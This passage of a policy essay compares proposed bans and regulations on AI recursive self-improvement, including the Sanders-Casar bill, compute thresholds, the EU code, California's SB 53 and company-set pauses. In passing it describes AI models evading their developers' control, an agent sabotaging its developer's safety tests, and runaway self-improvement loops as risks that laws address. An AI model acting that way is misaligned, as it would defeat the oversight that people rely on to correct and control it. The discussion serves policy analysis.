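Tom's Guide takes the milder view that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. Both statements can be true even if the bill prohibits the coding agent, because the pause depends on how much compute went into training, while the precursor ban depends on abilities, and the leading models are all good at programming. Reason's objection to the wording therefore seems right. Because the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, the vagueness could also matter a great deal to an executive deciding whether to keep using an agent.

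Better drafting could fix much of this. For example, Congress could set a numerical threshold for the acceleration, or restrict only the use of AI to develop models above a certain size. The invoice firm could then keep its agent, while a frontier company would have to show how it used the same agent.

### The case for banning it anyway

Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less persuasive, because governments regulate companies' work with dangerous viruses before it causes an epidemic, and if a self-improvement loop got out of control, there might be no time to legislate after the first serious harm.

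The sponsors make a similar argument. Sanders fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and considers it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their leaders admit they are losing control. Casar argues that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. In the press release, he describes the target more narrowly than the bill does, as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which would not cover the invoice firm.

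Some people inside AI companies agree with them. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the bill because he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, says the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Casar also cites a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70 per cent of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. The poll is evidence of public worry, but not of support for this definition of a precursor.

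The hardest question for the sponsors is what other countries would do. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), a radio interview, Casar says that the United States reached nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and that domestic limits would show it was serious about a deal. He adds that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so American rules combined with export controls would slow them too. This would work only in part, because Chinese developers would lose a source of improvement but keep their own researchers and chips. If a pause lasted longer than the American lead, Chinese developers could overtake American ones.

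President Trump wants the opposite of a ban. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him telling the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but called for a more measured approach.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the odds of a hearing. But unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. A president who opposes it could also veto it.

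### A narrower ban, and what it would have to define

Casar has since called for a narrower bill that would only ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. But Reason notes that the larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

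The narrower ban does not define recursive self-improvement, and almost everything about it would depend on that definition. If the term covers any use of AI to improve AI, the invoice firm would break the law every time its agent edits the training code. If it covers only a closed loop, the ban would stop nobody today, because people still set the research agenda at every company that has described its work. A definition based on a reinforcing loop would match the danger more closely, but METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to roughly estimate the acceleration, and regulators would have to make such an estimate at every frontier company.

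Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, would ban only the closed loop. He supports laws to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", but he opposes a ban on weak recursion, in which AI is an important input to better AI. He argues that the abilities such a ban would hold back have good uses as well as bad ones. Skill at designing chemicals could produce new materials as well as poisons, and a software flaw that a model finds might be one an enemy already knows about.

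He expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far, and considerably raise the risk from the best systems. To reduce that risk, he proposes requiring the largest companies to embed outside evaluators in their development teams, disclose worrying incidents even when nobody was hurt, maintain strong cybersecurity and undergo audits of their safety practices.

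A ban would restrict Ball's employer, among other companies, but his distinction is useful. Evaluators inside a company could see whether its researchers really make decisions or simply approve what agents recommend, a difference that is very hard to specify in a statute. His proposals are less effective if new models arrive too quickly for people to test. An evaluator can report that problem, but somebody still needs the authority to slow the company down.

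### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers can avoid some of these arguments by regulating models according to their training compute, which is much easier to measure than whether something counts as "greatly accelerate". The Sanders and Casar bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, the same level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier bill in the US Congress for a federal testing programme, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

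The higher threshold already looks out of date, since Anthropic stayed below it for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the lower threshold. Self-improvement makes this worse, because an automated researcher would, among other things, find ways to train models with less compute. The 2025 bill partly addresses the problem by letting the Secretary in charge propose a new definition.

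A British bill would regulate inputs more generally. It also uses the word "precursors", but to mean resources that developers could use to build superintelligence, which the government would monitor and restrict, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the human authorities. A coding agent at an invoice firm clearly doesn't meet that definition, though the chips it runs on might count as a precursor. Bills that individual members introduce without government backing very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

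### What Europe and California already require

The European Union comes closest to regulating automated AI research directly. Companies can sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to consider certain capabilities when they look for systemic risks, including the ability to automate AI research and development. Signatories must also assess the risk that people lose control of a model, and the chapter lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as one possible cause.

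The code doesn't ban that ability or set a level at which development must stop. Each company defines its own risk levels, decides what is acceptable, and commits to go ahead only if the risk is within those limits. This leaves the company about as much discretion as its own capability thresholds do, although it has to explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large developers of frontier models, again defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident, for example by evading its developer's control. The act doesn't mention automated AI research.

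The most relevant part of the law requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. These rules would cover an agent that sabotaged its developer's safety tests. A company whose research had become twice as fast would not have to report this unless it saw a catastrophic risk in it. The law also allows companies to redact trade secrets from what they publish, which could remove much of the best evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

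Neither the code nor the law would affect the invoice firm, because the duties fall on the company that developed the agent's model.

### Finding out first

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have NIST, the American standards agency, track AI's ability to improve itself, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. It would not prohibit anything. The bill's Republican co-lead, Pat Harrigan, wants to understand what AI's role in building AI means "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The government's existing arrangement is weaker. Under a June executive order, developers can voluntarily share models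 with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND look for government policies that would work well across a range of plausible futures. They find that neither AI companies nor leading hardware vendors systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas.

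Figures like these would be useful whether self-improvement turns out to be fast or slow. If AI-directed experiments rose from 5 to 50 per cent of a company's compute within a year, outsiders would know that AI was taking over more of the work of improving AI, even if the company's models were not yet improving any faster. Tighter control over what agents can access inside a company would also be worthwhile in either case, since agents already have an insider's access to code and data. A permanent ban is a much bigger gamble, because it would sacrifice a lot if the danger is distant.

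OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking. It already publishes some numbers, such as its agents' success rate on research tasks, but it chooses which ones and can stop at any time. A legal requirement would remove that choice and apply to its rivals too. The requirement would still need common definitions, because two companies could both report that AI does "half" of their research when one is counting code and the other working hours.

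### Limits that companies set for themselves

In July, OpenAI shut down a training service after the attack on Hugging Face and the breach of its own research systems. The pause shows that a frontier company can stop part of its training at short notice. But OpenAI was responding to a security emergency, and a self-improvement loop that sped up without any incident would not have triggered the same response.

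On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One plausible reason is that research continues during the delay. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, six weeks of progress make the delayed run about 23 per cent more efficient than it would have been in November. Other developers also keep training in the meantime. The estimate is a strong reason not to count the delay as a slowdown of the field. It doesn't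 show that the time is wasted, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to work on security and alignment, and it still gets the full six weeks for that.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Of all these measures, this one acts most directly on recursion, because it delays a new model's work on its own successor. If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the old one did, the wait sets the company back by little more than a day, compared with a week if it makes research twice as fast. The wait therefore slows the company most after a big jump in ability, when people have the most to gain from extra time to test the model.
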